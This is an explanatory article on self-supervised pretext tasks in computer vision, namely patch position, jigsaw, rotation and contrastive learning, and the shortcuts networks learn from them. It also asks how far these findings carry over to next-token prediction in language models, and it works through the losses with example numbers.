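# What research on self-supervised pretext tasks predicts about next-token prediction

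## What is a pretext task, and is next-token prediction one?

A pretext task is a prediction problem whose labels come from the data itself, and which researchers use to train a neural network's features for some other purpose. In a typical one, a program rotates a photograph and the network has to predict the angle. Researchers don't need the angle, but they hope that learning to predict it forces the network to learn something about the objects in the photographs, such as dogs and chairs, so that it then needs far fewer human-labelled examples to recognise them.

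An early use of the term in computer vision drew on an example from text. In *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015) described models that learn a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. They called that prediction a pretext because the goal was to learn the vectors, and then designed a similar task for images.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, train on a close variant of that word task. They predict the next token in a text, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Vision and speech researchers spent about a decade recording what their networks learned from each pretext task, including things they didn't want the networks to learn. How far those findings apply to language models depends partly on whether next-token prediction is a pretext task.

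### From a rotated photograph to a linear probe

Gidaris, Singh and Komodakis (2018), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning by Predicting Image Rotations*, made four copies of each training image, turned by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Each copy's label is the angle by which the program turned it, and the network outputs a probability for each of the four angles. Gidaris and colleagues argue that the network cannot do this well without finding the main object, recognising what it is and relating its position to the way such objects usually stand. The task depends on photographers mostly holding the camera level, and it fails for objects such as a ball, which look the same at every angle. A computer can make quarter turns by flipping the image and swapping rows for columns, which leaves no trace, whereas resizing an image leaves faint marks that a network could detect without learning anything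 about objects.

*Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, a survey by Ericsson, Gouk and colleagues (2021), describes how researchers reuse the trained network. The network has an encoder, which turns the image into a vector of features, and a small output head, which turns those features into the four probabilities. After training, researchers discard the head and keep the encoder. They attach a new head for the downstream task, which is the task they wanted to solve in the first place, such as naming the object in the picture. They can then retrain the whole network on that task, which is called fine-tuning, or freeze the encoder and train only the new head.

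A linear probe is a new head that is a linear classifier on top of a frozen encoder. It computes a weighted sum of the features for each category and picks the category with the highest sum. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compare probes to thermometers because they measure a layer of the network without changing the network.

Gidaris and colleagues trained a network to predict image rotations on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, without using the category labels. They then froze the network and trained probes to name the categories. A probe on the third layer was right 38.7% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the same kind of network trained on the human labels. An untrained network with random weights reached 16.9%, or 24.5% when the weights were rescaled. Blind guessing would score only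 0.1%, so the random network is the fairer baseline, and rotation prediction closed most of the gap between it and the label-trained network. At the fifth layer, accuracy fell to 36.5% for the rotation network but rose to 50.5% for the label-trained one. Gidaris and colleagues saw a similar decline on a smaller dataset, which they attributed to the later layers specialising in rotation.

A high probe score means that information is present in an easily readable form. A low score does not prove that the information is absent, and neither score shows that the network uses it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between containing information and making it readable with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as hexadecimal digits. The digits hold at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly enough to escape only from the photograph. Similarly,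 later layers of a network can never hold more information about the input than earlier ones, but in ResNet-50, a deep image network, the error of their probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

### The loss, for rotations and for words

Training adjusts a network's weights to bring down a number called the loss. For pretext tasks, Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, give a general form which, divided by the number of examples, is an average:

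$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(F(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ its machine-made label, $F$ the network, and $L$ the penalty for a single prediction. The usual penalty is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the correct label. If the network assigns equal probability to all four rotations, the penalty is ln 4, about 1.386, on every image. The penalty falls to about 0.105 when the network assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct rotation.

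Next-token prediction has the same shape. The input is a prefix of a text, everything up to some point, and the label is the token that comes next:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \ln p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $x_{<i}$ for the tokens before position $i$. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes next-token prediction as a sequence of classification problems. Each problem has one class for each token in the vocabulary, whereas rotation prediction has four classes.

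Take the sentence "The dog chased the ball", and suppose that each word is one token. As Raschka explains in an online introduction, five tokens give four predictions, because the first token has nothing before it. With invented probabilities:

| Prefix | True next token | Probability given to it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | dog | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| The dog | chased | 0.10 | 2.303 |
| The dog chased | the | 0.50 | 0.693 |
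| The dog chased the | ball | 0.20 | 1.609 |

The penalties add up to 7.601, and the loss is their average, 1.900. The model gave "chased" a probability of only 0.1, but the next prefix still contains "chased" because training always supplies the true earlier tokens. This is called teacher forcing. It lets the computer score all four positions at once, with a mask that blocks each position from using later tokens.

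Suppose further training raises the probability of "ball" from 0.20 to 0.40. The penalty for that word falls by 0.693, and the average falls to 1.727. The model might have learned that "the ball" is a common pair of words, or it might have come to represent that a dog is doing the chasing and that dogs chase balls. The loss is the same in both cases if the probabilities are the same.

### Two meanings of "shortcut"

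That ambiguity causes most of the problems with pretext tasks. Researchers call the easy way of solving a task a "shortcut", but they use the word in two senses.

In the older sense, a shortcut is a cue that solves the task but is useless for anything else. Doersch and colleagues warned that a pretext task must make the network extract "the desired information", which for them meant the content of the scene. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in a related way, for rules that score well on a standard benchmark but fail under harder conditions. In its toy example, a network is trained to tell stars from moons on pictures where the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, so it could only guess once the shapes moved. Calling this a failure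 assumes that the network was supposed to classify by shape, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

Minderer and colleagues drop that assumption and define a shortcut as any easily learned feature that predicts the pretext label and allows the network to stop learning once it has found it. A watermark is one example. Its lettering shows which way up a photograph is, so a network can solve rotation prediction by learning a little about text and nothing about objects. When they added a small arrow to the images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the accuracy of a probe trained on the resulting features fell from 81.8% to 17.8%. The same paper trains a second network to erase such cues. But a dog's eyes are also an easy cue to rotation, and they are useful for recognising dogs. Even the watermark would be useful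 if the downstream task were to detect watermarks. Since people choose the downstream task after the encoder is finished, nobody can know beforehand which cues will be useful.

This is a good argument for vision and a better one for language models, which people put to uses that no one listed during training. Someone trying to establish who wrote a letter needs the author's style, which only distracts a reader who wants the facts. It is therefore best to reserve "shortcut" for an easily learned cue that solves the training task without the features the task was meant to teach, and to treat the cue's usefulness as a separate question. The arrow shows why that question still matters, because a cue that is harmless in itself can do damage by removing the network's need to learn other things.

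### Where next-token prediction fits and where it does not

Ericsson and colleagues define self-supervision as predicting one part of the input, or a label a program can derive from it, given another part. Next-token prediction meets that definition, and it was also a pretext task in the full sense when its current use began. The university course text *Pretraining* describes how OpenAI trained its first GPT model in 2018 to predict the next token of raw text, then fine-tuned it on whichever task the company cared about.

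The resemblance to vision goes further than the workflow. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, rewrite the next-token loss in the form of a joint-embedding objective, a kind of training common in vision. Such training gives similar vectors to the two members of a positive pair, for instance two crops of one photograph, and adds a term that stops every input from ending up with the same vector. For a prefix $c$ followed by token $y$, the loss is

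$$-\langle h(c), w_y\rangle + \ln \sum_v e^{\langle h(c), w_v\rangle}$$

where $h(c)$ is the model's vector for the prefix and $w_v$ its vector for token $v$. The first term rewards a close match between the prefix and its true continuation. The second keeps the model from simply raising every token's score together. The positive pair is a prefix and what follows it in the same document. The algebra is exact, but it does not carry over everything known about joint-embedding training. Balestriero and LeCun's theorems assume one encoder, where next-token prediction has a separate table of token vectors, and so they treat the consequences as predictions to test.

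Next-token prediction appears to differ from rotation prediction in two ways. First, its labels are natural. The next word is already in the text, whereas someone had to think of rotating photographs, and no one would otherwise have asked about the angle. Second, people wanted the prediction itself long before they wanted the features learned from it. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) traces the procedure to Markov and to Shannon's work of 1948, and describes its aim as a model that outputs human-like text.

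The other difference is that a language model keeps its predictor after training. Vision researchers discard the rotation head, so how well it judges angles no longer matters to them. A language model writes by predicting a token, appending it and predicting again, so flaws in its predictions appear in its answers. In the worked example, multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.0005, the model's probability for the rest of the sentence given "The". A next-token predictor is thus also a model of how likely whole texts are. Ericsson and colleagues class such models as generative modelling, which they contrast with self-supervision. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that minimising the next-token loss yields text that a test examining a limited run of tokens cannot distinguish from the training text.

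Still, most people who use a chatbot want advice or working code, not a likely continuation of a web page. As Raschka notes, the objective provides no labels for factual correctness or helpfulness, and later training has to supply much of that. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare the change to Play-Doh, which began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started reformulating it for play. Their argument applies best to models that have been through post-training, the later stage that turns a base model into an assistant. It suggests that next-token prediction is a pretext task to the extent that people use the trained model for something other than predicting text, which is most of what they do with it today. The lessons from images may still not hold for text, because the two kinds of data differ.

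### Features, tendencies and their sources

If next-token prediction is a pretext task, we should ask what a model learns from it beyond what the objective specifies, as vision researchers did for their pretext tasks. Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, similarly asks what information token prediction puts into a model's vectors and why that information should help with other tasks. Models also learn features that do not help predict the very next token, as *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) discusses.

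A model can "acquire" either features or dispositions. A feature is information carried in the model's internal vectors, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations, such as agreeing with whoever is speaking. A probe can detect a feature, but detecting a disposition requires observing the model's output in many settings. For example, a model could clearly represent that a claim is false and still continue the text as if it were true, because the preceding text was plainly written by someone who believed it. This distinction rarely matters in vision, because an encoder has no behaviour until a head is attached.

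*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) shows that language models with similar outputs can have different internal representations, which affect how well they generalize after fine-tuning. Yang and Park trained 278 small language models on statements about the geography of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The models differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data, and their final losses were within 5% of each other. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model on a new task about angles, using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on groups that mixed the two. Accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. When two poor models were trained to imitate a good model's next-token probabilities, their outputs became closer to the good model's,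 but their accuracy stayed at the floor. Training them to copy its internal vectors raised their accuracy to 0.28 and 0.27. The copying result also held in two versions of Pythia, a family of small but real language models. The experiment measured behaviour only as token probabilities on training text, which is much narrower than a disposition, so it separates features from outputs but does not test tendencies.

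What a model learns may come from its objective or its data. To isolate the effect of the objective, Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders of the same size on the same photo captions with different objectives. They then measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the photographed scene alone determined each encoder's vectors, rather than the wording of a particular caption. An encoder trained to match different captions of the same photograph scored 0.804, while one trained on next-token prediction scored 0.608. The matching encoder's training also used information about which captions belonged together, but this does not seem to explain the gap, because the next-token model's agreement with an image encoder barely changed when they gave it pairs of captions for the same photograph.

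Minderer and colleagues instead kept rotation prediction and changed the images. On ImageNet, which has many dogs, the easy cues were dogs. On frames from YouTube videos, they were overlaid text and strong horizontal and vertical edges. The researchers suspect the edges came from the black bars around the picture.

In language, it can be harder to separate the effects of the objective from those of the data. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reviews studies in which training on meaningless synthetic data brought some of the usual benefits of pretraining, and takes them as a sign that the objective matters more than the data. But the same review concludes that structure matters more than meaning. Meaningless data can have plenty of structure, and any benefit from it is still an effect of the data.

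Geirhos and colleagues argue that a network's architecture and optimisation method, as well as its objective and data, affect which solutions it learns. Yang and Park's 278 models shared all four, yet a change of seed was enough to make the difference between a good model and a bad one. A trait found in one trained model may therefore be due to chance in that training run.

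## What did networks learn from patch, jigsaw and rotation tasks?

Between 2015 and 2018, vision researchers designed several pretext tasks by hand that they hoped a network could solve only by recognising objects and their parts. In the best-known tasks, the network predicts the relative position of two patches from a photograph, puts shuffled patches back in order, restores the colours of a greyscale picture, or predicts how far a picture was rotated. All of these tasks taught networks something about objects, but networks also solved some of them through shortcuts unrelated to objects, which researchers had to find and block one at a time.

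### Relative patch position and the camera lens

Doersch and colleagues cut two square patches from one photograph. The second patch lies in one of eight positions around the first, such as directly above it or to its lower left, and the network has to predict which. If one patch shows a cat's face and the other an ear, a network that recognises both can predict that the ear belongs above the face.

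They rejected more obvious tasks. Predicting missing pixels is much harder than predicting a missing word, because the same object can produce many different pixels. Spotting a patch swapped in from another photograph is too easy, because a network could do it by comparing lighting and colours. Two patches from the same photograph share their lighting and colours, so the network can't use them to find the answer.

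Each patch passes separately through the same stack of layers, and only the last few layers receive information from both patches. As a result, most of the recognition happens in the layers that handle a single patch, which are the layers researchers keep. Doersch and colleagues also expected two shortcuts, textures that continue from one patch into the next and long lines that cross both. To prevent these, they left a gap of about half a patch's width between the patches and moved each patch at random by up to seven pixels.

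These precautions were not enough, because of chromatic aberration. A lens bends different colours of light by slightly different amounts, so in some cameras the green image is slightly smaller than the red and blue images. This leaves green and magenta fringes that grow towards the borders of the photograph. A network can use the fringes to tell where in the photograph each patch came from, and then easily work out the patches' relative position.

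Doersch and colleagues noticed the problem when they checked which patches the network represented with similar vectors. Some matches came from the same place in the frame and had nothing else in common. To confirm the cause, they trained another network to predict a patch's coordinates. On the 10% of images where it did best, its error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. Selecting the best images understates the network's typical error, so a better comparison is the same test with the green-magenta differences removed, where the error rose to 0.321.

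They removed those differences by multiplying the red, green and blue values of every pixel by the matrix

$$B = I - \frac{a^{T}a}{a\,a^{T}}, \qquad a = (-1,\ 2,\ -1)$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $a$ is the direction from magenta to green in colour space. The multiplication turns a pure green pixel, (0, 1, 0), into the grey (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and a magenta pixel, (1, 0, 1), into a lighter grey. People hardly notice the change in a photograph. Replacing two of each patch's three colour channels with faint noise instead worked about equally well.

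The researchers tested the features by fine-tuning the network to find objects in Pascal VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs. The network scored 46.3 out of 100 for detection after patch training, compared with 39.8 when it started from random weights. A similar network trained on ImageNet's labels scored 54.2.

The network also learned things its designers did not have in mind. Its accuracy on the task was 39.2% inside the boxes that mark objects and 38.4% overall, compared with 12.5% for guessing. It was thus almost as sensitive to the layout of the rest of the scene as to objects, though the designers had expected objects to be easier. When they fine-tuned it to estimate which way surfaces face, its average error was 33.2 degrees, compared with 33.3 degrees for the network trained on labels. Doersch and colleagues suggest that training a network to name objects does little to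 make it learn their geometry.

### Jigsaw puzzles and the value of each remedy

Even a person sometimes can't tell the relative position of two patches from those patches alone. In *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles*, Noroozi and Favaro (2016) therefore gave the network nine tiles at once. Each place in the grid can hold only one tile, so placing the other tiles may leave only one place for an ambiguous tile.

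Noroozi and Favaro divide a square crop of a photograph into a three-by-three grid, cut a smaller tile from a random spot within each cell, and shuffle the tiles. Nine tiles have 362,880 possible orders, from which they select up to 1,000. The network outputs a probability for each selected order. As in the patch task, the same layers process each tile separately before the last layers compare them. Noroozi and Favaro argue that a network that received all the tiles together from the start would compare textures along the tile borders, as people do with real puzzles, without needing to understand the object.

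They describe four shortcuts and a remedy for each:

- If every photograph appeared in only one order, the network could learn to assign each tile to a fixed place by its appearance. They made about 69 different puzzles from each photograph, so that the same tile turned up in many places.
- Edges continue from one tile to the next. The random cropping leaves a gap between tiles.
- Neighbouring tiles tend to have similar brightness and contrast. They normalised each tile, which gives all tiles the same average and spread of pixel values.
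- Colour fringes show how far a tile was from the centre. They made 30% of the training images greyscale and shifted the colour channels of the others by up to two pixels.

They then trained the network without one remedy at a time, and measured both its accuracy on the puzzles and its detection score on Pascal VOC after fine-tuning:

| Gap | Normalised tiles | Shifted colours | Puzzle accuracy | Detection score |
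|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | 98% | 47.7 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 90% | 43.5 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 89% | 51.1 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 88% | 52.6 |

Leaving out any one remedy made the network better at puzzles and worse at detection, but the size of the puzzle gain was a poor predictor of the detection loss. Removing the gap raised puzzle accuracy by 10 points and lowered detection by 4.9, while removing normalisation raised puzzle accuracy by only 2 points and lowered detection by 9.1. Gidaris and colleagues report a detection score of 43.4 for the same type of network starting from random weights, so jigsaw training without normalisation seems to have hardly helped at all. Chromatic aberration, the most surprising of these shortcuts, lowered detection the least, by 1.5 points. That result is also the least certain, since Noroozi and Favaro give a single score for each row and no margin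 of error.

A harder puzzle does not always teach more, because there are different ways to make it hard. Noroozi and Favaro varied the list of orders and found:

| Orders on the list | Average number of places in which two orders differ | Puzzle accuracy | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.00 | 71% | 53.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.99 | 54% | 50.2 |
| 100 | 8.08 | 88% | 52.6 |
| 6 | 9.00 | 99% | 49.7 |

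If the network only has to tell apart six very different tile orders, the jigsaw puzzle is too easy. With 1,000 similar orders, two of them may differ only in where they put two tiles of blue sky, and the network can't tell these apart by knowing about objects. "Unsupervised Learning of Visual Representations by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles" concludes that a good task is "neither simple nor ambiguous".

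Remedies can also destroy useful information. *Self-supervised visual feature learning with curriculum* (Keshav and Delattre, 2020) trained networks on four-tile puzzles made from STL-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Random cropping of the tiles helped most. Adding normalisation and random greyscale reduced accuracy on both the puzzles and image classification. Normalisation alone made no difference to the features, although it had been the most valuable remedy for nine-tile puzzles. A remedy's value therefore seems to depend on the details of the task. Chroma blurring, described in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (Mundhenk, Ho and Chen, 2017), is a gentler remedy for colour fringes. On a photograph of a goldfish, it replaced the green fringe with the red of the fish, whereas greyscale would have removed the red as well.

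### Rotation, colourization and a comparison of the four

Rotation prediction needed no such treatment of the images, since quarter turns leave no traces of image processing. Gidaris and colleagues compared different sets of angles using a three-layer classifier on top of the frozen features to name CIFAR-10 categories. The classifier was right 89.1% of the time with four angles, 88.5% with eight, and 87.5% with only 0 and 180 degrees. They suspect that two choices provide too little to learn from, while turns of 45 degrees are hard to tell apart and may leave processing traces. They also mapped the network's responses to pictures, which were strongest around eyes, noses, tails and heads.

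In colourization, the network takes a greyscale picture and assigns each pixel to one of 313 colours. Researchers hope that the network has to recognise grass to predict that it is probably green.

Gidaris and colleagues collected results for all four tasks with AlexNet, an early image network with five convolutional layers. The first two columns give the accuracy of linear probes on the third layer at classifying ImageNet images by category and images in the Places dataset by scene type, of which there are 205. The last column gives the detection score after fine-tuning. All pretext training used ImageNet photographs.

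| Training | Objects | Scenes | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 16.9% | 19.8% | 43.4 |
| Relative patch position | 30.2% | 31.9% | 51.1 |
| Colourization | 30.4% | 29.6% | 46.9 |
| Jigsaw | 34.0% | 35.0% | 53.2 |
| Rotation | 38.7% | 35.1% | 54.4 |
| ImageNet labels | 44.2% | 38.4% | 56.8 |

Rotation led jigsaw by almost five points on objects but was level with it on scenes. The contrast was sharper when Minderer and colleagues used the larger network ResNet-50. Rotation was still the best for objects, at 46.6% compared with 40.2% for relative patch position, but for scenes relative patch position reached 41.1% and rotation 39.2%. Rotation appears to teach a network about the main object in a picture, and the patch task more about how a scene is laid out.

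Part of this may come from ImageNet, which consists mostly of pictures of single objects. In *Extending and Analyzing Self-Supervised Learning Across Domains*, Wallace and Hariharan (2020) trained networks directly on pictures of indoor scenes. Probes classified the type of room correctly for 42% of pictures after rotation training and 33% after jigsaw training. Wallace and Hariharan used a smaller network and did not test the patch task, so this is only a hint that rotation can also teach a network about scenes when it is trained on them.

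### Finding shortcuts with a second network

Researchers had to notice each of these shortcuts before they could block it. Minderer and colleagues automated the search with a second network, which they call a lens. The lens slightly alters each training image before the encoder tries to solve the pretext task on it. Training adjusts the encoder to lower the pretext loss and the lens to raise it.

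With no other constraint, the lens could simply blank out the picture. Its own loss therefore includes a penalty for every change to a pixel:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lens}} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{pretext}} + \lambda \sum_{i} \lVert x_i - G(x_i) \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is the original image, $G(x_i)$ is the altered one, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily changes are penalized. The lens can best lower this loss by making small changes that do the most harm to the encoder's predictions, which means erasing the cues that the encoder relies on most. The encoder then has to learn other features. For tasks with a fixed set of answers, Minderer and colleagues also tried a version in which the lens pushes the encoder towards the answer to which it assigns the lowest probability.

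The lens cannot distinguish useless cues from useful ones, so the encoder also trains on unaltered versions of most images, and the final features combine those from the altered and original images.

The first tests of the lens used CIFAR-10 images with artificial shortcuts. On images with an added arrow, the lens raised a probe's accuracy from 17.8% to 76.8%, close to the 81.8% for clean images. On images with artificial colour fringes, it raised accuracy from 19.3% to 73.5%. These shortcuts were small, obvious and present in every image, which makes them about the easiest case for such a method.

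On ordinary ImageNet photographs the gains were smaller, between 1.8 and 3.7 points depending on the task. These gains came on top of the usual hand-made remedies, which Minderer and colleagues had already applied. But some of the improvement may not be due to erased shortcuts. On rotation, a standard technique that adds tiny disruptive patterns to the images gained 1.5 points, compared with 2.0 for the lens.

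The difference between an image and the lens's altered version also shows which cues the encoder was using. In rotation training, the lens altered the heads and feet of animals, as well as text and watermarks. When changes were penalised most heavily, it altered only the most useful details, such as a dog's eyes and nose, and with a lower penalty it also altered the legs. In relative patch training, it altered the colour fringes at sharp edges, which confirms what Doersch and colleagues had found by chance. In jigsaw training, it made broad colour changes towards the borders of the image, which suggests that the network had been matching colours across neighbouring tiles.

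Minderer and colleagues also used a task called exemplar. A program makes several copies of each photograph, changing their position, size and colours, and the network learns to give copies of the same photograph similar vectors. In this task the lens changed the colour of the whole picture, so the network had probably been recognising photographs by their main colour.

To see which shortcuts the tasks share, they measured how much the lens changed each image in each task. The lens tended to make large changes to the same images in the patch and jigsaw tasks, so these two are vulnerable to similar shortcuts. For rotation and exemplar the relationship was negative, so images with strong cues for one task tended to have weak cues for the other. They suggest that training on both together might work well, since a cue that solves one would not solve the other.

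These pictures may explain why rotation gave good results on objects. The network uses the easiest cue in every task. In rotation, that cue is often part of an animal, while in the patch tasks it is often a property of the camera or the tile borders.

### Shape, texture and pose

Networks trained on ImageNet labels tend to recognise objects by texture, whereas people go by shape. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) measured how far this depends on the training task. They used 1,200 images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a knife with elephant skin. A network's shape bias is the percentage of images it classified by shape, out of those where it named either the shape or the texture correctly.

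After pretext training, the researchers froze the convolutional layers and trained new final layers to classify ImageNet images. The table also gives the percentage of all test images for which the network named the shape or the texture.

| Network and training | Shape bias | Named the shape | Named the texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, labels | 29.8% | 17.5% | 41.2% |
| AlexNet, rotation | 47.0% | 21.6% | 24.3% |
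| AlexNet, exemplar | 29.9% | 12.6% | 29.5% |
| ResNet-50, labels | 21.9% | 13.5% | 48.2% |
| ResNet-50, rotation | 32.3% | 14.2% | 29.8% |
| ResNet-50, exemplar | 14.4% | 7.5% | 44.7% |

Rotation training gave the highest shape bias in both networks. Hermann and colleagues suggest this is because a texture such as fur looks much the same at any angle, so it does not help to predict the rotation. But the last two columns show that the main effect of rotation training was to make the networks worse at recognising textures. In ResNet-50, it barely improved shape recognition, from 13.5% to 14.2%. Exemplar training, a forerunner of contrastive methods, did not increase shape bias.

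The training objective also mattered less than how the images were altered. Distorting colours, blurring, adding noise and cropping away less of each image raised the shape bias of a ResNet-50 trained on labels from 19.5% to 62.2%, several times the effect of switching from labels to rotation.

Shape bias describes a network's decisions, which can differ from what its features represent. Linear probes on the convolutional layers of an AlexNet trained with labels identified the shape in these images 77.9% of the time and the texture 65.6% of the time. The network itself usually classified them by texture, so its final layers made little use of the shape information.

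A task can also teach a network to ignore something that matters later. Wallace and Hariharan trained networks separately on 16 collections of images, ranging from birds to slides of human tissue. After rotation training on birds, the network's closest matches for a picture were birds in the same pose with completely different colours. Matching by pose helps a network judge whether a bird is upright, but it is a poor way to tell species apart. Rotation gave the best features on average for internet photographs, for symbols such as house numbers, and for scenes and textures. On biological images it did worse than random weights. Many of these images have no right way up, so a network can't tell how far they have been rotated.

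They then asked whether networks need to recognise what is in a picture to solve each task. A network that judges the angle by first recognising the kind of object should do badly on kinds it did not see in training, so they trained on half of the categories in each collection and tested on all of them. Rotation training gave the best features in the collections where rotation prediction carried over worst to new categories. In those cases the network had apparently learned to tell the categories apart to predict the angle. Jigsaw solving carried over well to new categories in almost every collection, whether or not the features were good, so it depended much less on recognising what was in the picture. They conclude that rotation is "by far the most semantically meaningful task".

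Wallace and Hariharan suggest that jigsaw training still produces useful features because it may spread images out in feature space, letting a linear classifier separate almost any groups, regardless of meaning. To test this, they shuffled the labels and measured how well a linear classifier could fit them. Across the 16 collections, the fit to random labels correlated with the fit to the true labels at 0.59 for jigsaw and 0.45 for rotation. With so few collections, a difference of that size could easily be chance, and the test measures only how well a classifier fits its training images. The result on new categories is better evidence that jigsaw training depends less on meaning.

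### Does a better pretext score mean better features?

Labels are expensive, so researchers would like to judge a network by its score on the pretext task alone. Within a single training run, this seems to work. Gidaris and colleagues paused rotation training after every 20 passes through the training images and trained a new classifier on the features learned so far. As the network got better at predicting rotations, its features became more useful for recognizing objects.

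A network's score on a pretext task is a misleading measure of its features when the available cues differ. In the jigsaw experiments, the network trained without gaps between tiles solved 98% of puzzles but had worse features than the one trained with gaps, which solved 88%. Wallace and Hariharan found more extreme cases. On Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, a network solved 77% of jigsaw puzzles by matching up the ends of lines, but probes on its features identified only about a quarter of the characters, compared with 79% for a network trained on labels. On slides of colon cancer tissue, a network predicted rotation with 95% accuracy from some cue that the researchers could not identify. Probes on its features identified the type of tissue less than 60% of the time, compared with 79% for a network with random weights.

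Comparisons between network architectures are harder to interpret, because two large studies seem to disagree. Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, trained a range of image networks on several pretext tasks and tested the frozen features with probes. They found that the pretext score did not predict how good the features were. Liu, Dollár and colleagues (2020), in *Are Labels Necessary for Neural Architecture Search?*, found that pretext scores ranked architectures in a similar order to accuracy on labelled categories. They sampled 500 architectures from each of two families and tested rotation, jigsaw and colourization. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was typically above 0.8. In one family it stayed at about 0.8 even when the pretext task used the small images of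 CIFAR-10 and the labelled task used ImageNet.

The two studies measured different things. Liu and colleagues trained each architecture from scratch twice, once on the pretext task and once on the labels, so no features carried over. Their result means that architectures good at learning one task from images are usually good at learning another. They suggest that this may depend mainly on the statistics of natural images, which both tasks share. Kolesnikov and colleagues instead kept each network's weights after pretext training, so they tested what the network had learned from the task.

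An architecture can do well on the first test and badly on the second. One likely reason is that architectures differ in which layers hold useful information. The last layers of a rotation-trained AlexNet specialise in the angle, whereas Kolesnikov and colleagues found that in ResNets the layer just before the output gave the best features. Two networks could therefore predict rotations equally well but have very different amounts of object information in the layer that a probe reads. The ranking of the tasks can also change with the architecture. On ImageNet objects, jigsaw beat relative patch position by 3.8 points in AlexNet but lost to it by 3.0 in ResNet-50, although other details of the training changed as well.

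A pretext score is thus a reasonable guide to how far a network's training has progressed, and to which architecture to train from scratch on labels. But it does not reliably show which of two trained networks has better features if they differ in architecture or available cues. Similarly, two language models with equal loss may not have equally useful features.

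## What do contrastive methods learn, and what do they suppress?

By 2020 contrastive learning, a development of the exemplar task, had overtaken pretext tasks based on patches, jigsaws and rotations. The network learns to give similar vectors to two altered copies, called views, of the same photograph, and different vectors to views of other photographs. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version called SimCLR. A linear probe on a ResNet-50 trained this way classified 69.3% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 55.4% for rotation prediction on a network with more than three times as many weights.

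Researchers have studied feature suppression most closely in contrastive learning. Feature suppression is the failure to learn one predictive feature because an easier one already lowers the loss. The arrow in the rotation experiments had this effect. In contrastive learning, experimenters can add an easy cue of known size to both views and measure what the network stops learning.

### The loss, term by term

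SimCLR makes two views of each photograph in a batch. For each view, it crops a random region, enlarges it, distorts its colours and blurs it, using new random settings each time. The two views form a positive pair, and the views of all the other photographs in the batch are their negatives, so in a batch of 4,096 photographs each view has 8,190 negatives. An encoder turns each view into a vector, and a small network called a projection head turns that vector into a second one. The program computes the loss on these second vectors. Researchers discard the projection head after training.

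For a view $i$ with partner $j$, the loss is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\ln \frac{e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{s_{ik}/\tau}}$$

$s_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which ranges from −1 when they point in opposite directions to 1 when they point the same way. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive number chosen by the researcher. The fraction is the probability the network assigns to the true partner, so the loss is again cross-entropy, with the other views in the batch as the classes. Researchers call it the InfoNCE loss.

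Suppose a batch has only two photographs, one of a dog on grass and one of a boat at sea. One view of the dog then has a partner and two negatives. With invented similarities and a temperature of 0.5:

| Compared with | Similarity | $e^{s/\tau}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other view of the dog | 0.9 | 6.050 | 0.696 |
| First view of the boat | 0.3 | 1.822 | 0.210 |
| Second view of the boat | −0.1 | 0.819 | 0.094 |

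The loss is −ln 0.696, or 0.362, which is the sum of two terms. The first, −0.9/0.5 = −1.8, falls as the partners become more similar. The second, 2.162, is the logarithm of the sum of the third column, and it falls as the views become less similar to each other. If the network gave every view the same vector, the first term would reach its minimum of −2, but the second would rise to 3.099. The loss would then be 1.099, or ln 3, the same as for random guessing.

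The temperature determines how much each negative counts. The first view of the boat contributes 69% of the negatives' share of the sum at a temperature of 0.5 and 98% at 0.1, so lowering the temperature concentrates training on the negatives that are hardest for the network to tell from the original.

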